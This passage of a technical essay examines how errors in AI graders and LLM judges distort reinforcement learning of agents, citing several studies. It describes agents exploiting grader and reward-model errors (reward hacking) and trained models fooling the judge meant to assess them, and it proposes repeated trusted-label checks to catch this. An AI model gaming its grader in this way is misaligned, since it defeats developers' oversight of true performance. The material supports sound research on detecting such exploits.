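Many ties are unavoidable with 0/1 labels. When two of eight runs succeed, for example, even correct labels tie 16 of the 28 pairs. The uniformity rate is more useful for success labels, and a developer can calculate it before training without any human labels. A high rate means that the tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent, or that the grader fails to distinguish between the agent's runs, and a few trusted labels will usually show which.

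### A check can test the wrong distinction

In Yu's main experiment with a language model as judge, a nearly perfect score before training was followed by complete failure. The spacecraft had to land on the left half of the pad, a requirement that is not part of the simulator's own reward. Before training, Yu gave the judge pairs of landings, one on each half, and it chose the left one in 98% of cases. In the first training experiment, the spacecraft crashed in every episode of all five runs.

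An untrained agent hardly ever lands, so early in training nearly all the comparisons were between two crashes, a kind of pair the test had not included. The judge could not distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact because the text descriptions it was given left out the spacecraft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground.

Yu added the missing details and trained five more agents. In all five runs, at least 97% of the episodes that did not end in a crash finished on the left, so the agents had learned the requirement from the judge's labels. But only 27% of episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective. In this experiment, the judge's labels matched the true comparisons 60% to 69% of the time, but accuracy was still near chance on crashes of similar severity.

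These were short control tasks with comparisons instead of success labels. A grader that issues 0/1 labels does not have to rank two crashes, because it should reject both. But the same mistake is easy to make with agents. A judge may correctly separate finished notes from runs that never opened the notes application, then fail on the unsaved notes the agent produces in most attempts. If the judge also gives progress scores, as some do, it has to rank failures, and the check should test that ranking directly.

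The remedy is to test whether the grader can distinguish between several attempts at the same task by the untrained agent. Later checks should use attempts from the current agent, because the distinctions that matter change as it learns.

### Errors shift as the agent improves

Zhou and colleagues' *Variation in Verification*, which Gupta and Joshi cite, describes the judge mentioned earlier whose rate of catching wrong answers fell from 68% to 17%. That judge also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

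Suppose an agent's grader drifts this far during training, while the agent's true success rate rises from 20% to 60% and the grader's false-negative rate stays at 10%.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| True success | 20% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 32% | 83% |
| Average reward | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Precision | 41% | 62% |
| Youden's J | 0.58 | 0.07 |

The reward doubles and precision improves, but the labels barely distinguish successes from failures anymore. Precision rises only because the agent succeeds more often, so a developer who tracked precision alone would wrongly conclude that the grader had improved.

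Zhou and colleagues compared different models without training any of them against the judge, so Gupta and Joshi treat drift as a hypothesis for graders that have an answer key. Drift is not inevitable, since in Zhang's experiment with leaky coding tests the share of rewarded programs that were wrong hardly changed during training.

### Training finds the errors

A fixed set of runs reveals only the judge's mistakes on those runs, while training makes the agent produce more of whatever earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Mahmoud and colleagues that used the weak judge of medical answers mentioned earlier. Compared with a panel of stronger models, the judge made 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives, which looks accurate enough for training. But during training, the share of its newly credited criteria that were wrong grew to 65%.

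An ordinary false-positive rate covers all the criteria an answer fails to meet, including many that training never affects. The 65% covers only the criteria on which the verdict changed in the model's favour, and those changes appear as progress in the judge's scores.

A stronger judge showed no such trend, but judges that worked without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. So the rubric itself probably rewarded the wrong qualities, and comparing a judge with others that use the same rubric cannot reveal that.

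Searching a grader for weaknesses before training does not rule out failures during training. Gupta and Joshi mention a process reward model that resisted deliberate attacks but was exploited during reinforcement learning. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues found that a grader with fewer errors at the start can train a worse model.

A model's accuracy can stay constant while the agent exploits its errors. In one of Yu's experiments, a learned model supplied the advantages for a simulated running robot. The robot improved for about 1.2 million steps and then steadily got worse, while the model's accuracy in comparing positions stayed at about 67%. Yu attributes the decline to the robot exploiting the model's errors about actions, which a test on positions does not measure. Repeating the original check during training is therefore not enough if the check does not measure the errors the agent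 exploits.

### What to repeat during training

The most useful measurement is a set of trusted labels on the agent's current runs. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the model had settled into empty outputs within about 170 updates. In two others, the reward diverged from true performance after about 250 and 450 updates. Checking these labels every 50 to 100 updates would have caught all three exploits early, although the timing may differ for agents on longer tasks.

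Thirty accepted runs per check are enough to detect a large change. If the share of false positives among them rises from 20% to 50%, the difference is about 2.6 standard errors. Labelling thirty runs would take about 24 hours of work at the pace of Sun and colleagues' annotators. The developer should also label some rejected runs, since precision can rise while J falls. It makes sense to use some of the labels on tasks where the grader used to reject the agent's runs and now accepts them, because false progress would appear there first.

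These labels also give an estimate of true success to compare with the reward. If the grader's error rates stay fixed, the average reward changes by J times the change in true success. With a J of 0.7, a gain of 20 points in true success raises the reward by 14 points. If the reward rises faster than true success, the grader has begun to accept more failures or reject fewer successes. Rejecting fewer successes is often harmless, for example when the agent has learned to use a format the grader accepts, so someone has to read the runs to find out which change has happened.

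If a program can check some tasks exactly, the developer can keep those tasks out of training and use the program only for measurement. Another model is a weaker substitute for such a program. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to write from judges with step-by-step reasoning, and the models' outputs also fooled the stronger judge that was supposed to measure true quality. So at least some of the trusted labels should come from people.

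Developers should check results for each type of task, because an average can hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, while their average success on the first attempt stayed flat or rose. The average can hold up in this way when a model becomes more reliable on the problems it still solves. Developers can detect the loss by measuring success over several attempts as well as one. They should also track how often an agent reports that a task is impossible, since a rise on one type of task may mean that harsh grading has taught the agent to give up.

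When a grader often disagrees with the trusted labels, it is worth examining the disagreements before changing the grader, because the labels may be wrong. Yu's judges agreed with the simulator only 62% to 66% of the time when one spacecraft had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the spacecraft was already standing still on both legs. The simulator gave no landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly, a condition the judges' instructions did not mention.

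If the grader is at fault, the safest course is to repair it and resume from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, because repairing the grader alone may not undo what the agent has learned. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, models usually kept producing the trigger even when an exact check graded some of the updates.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol that would make studies of grading errors easier to compare. The table lists its main items as they apply to agents.

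| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Version, settings and output limit, whether it judges whole runs or steps, and which grader scores the final test |
| Errors | Both error rates, or J with an interval, on the agent's own runs at the start and end of training; whether the errors are random or systematic; attempts to fool a judge; the share of runs without a valid verdict |
| Training | True success beside the reward; the final checkpoint as well as the best one; success over several attempts; variation between seeds |
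| Final test | More than one family of models; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; tasks newer than the model; results by category |
| Data | Audits of the answer keys; the grader's verdicts; the code |

For agents that act over many steps, the report should also state which screenshots and text the judge receives, the step limit, and the share of runs that a website blocked. Measuring errors only at the start and end of training is enough for a published comparison, but a developer who does this will find an exploit only after spending the whole training budget.

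*DigiRL* (2024) and *ZeroGUI* (2025) trained agents on models' verdicts, contrary to the survey's further claim that training studies of agentic verification "do not yet exist". Sumyk and Kosovan, Wang and colleagues, and the study of SWE-Gym trained agents with graders whose errors they had examined. None of these studies measured both error rates repeatedly during training, so the evidence for drift in graders of agents remains indirect.
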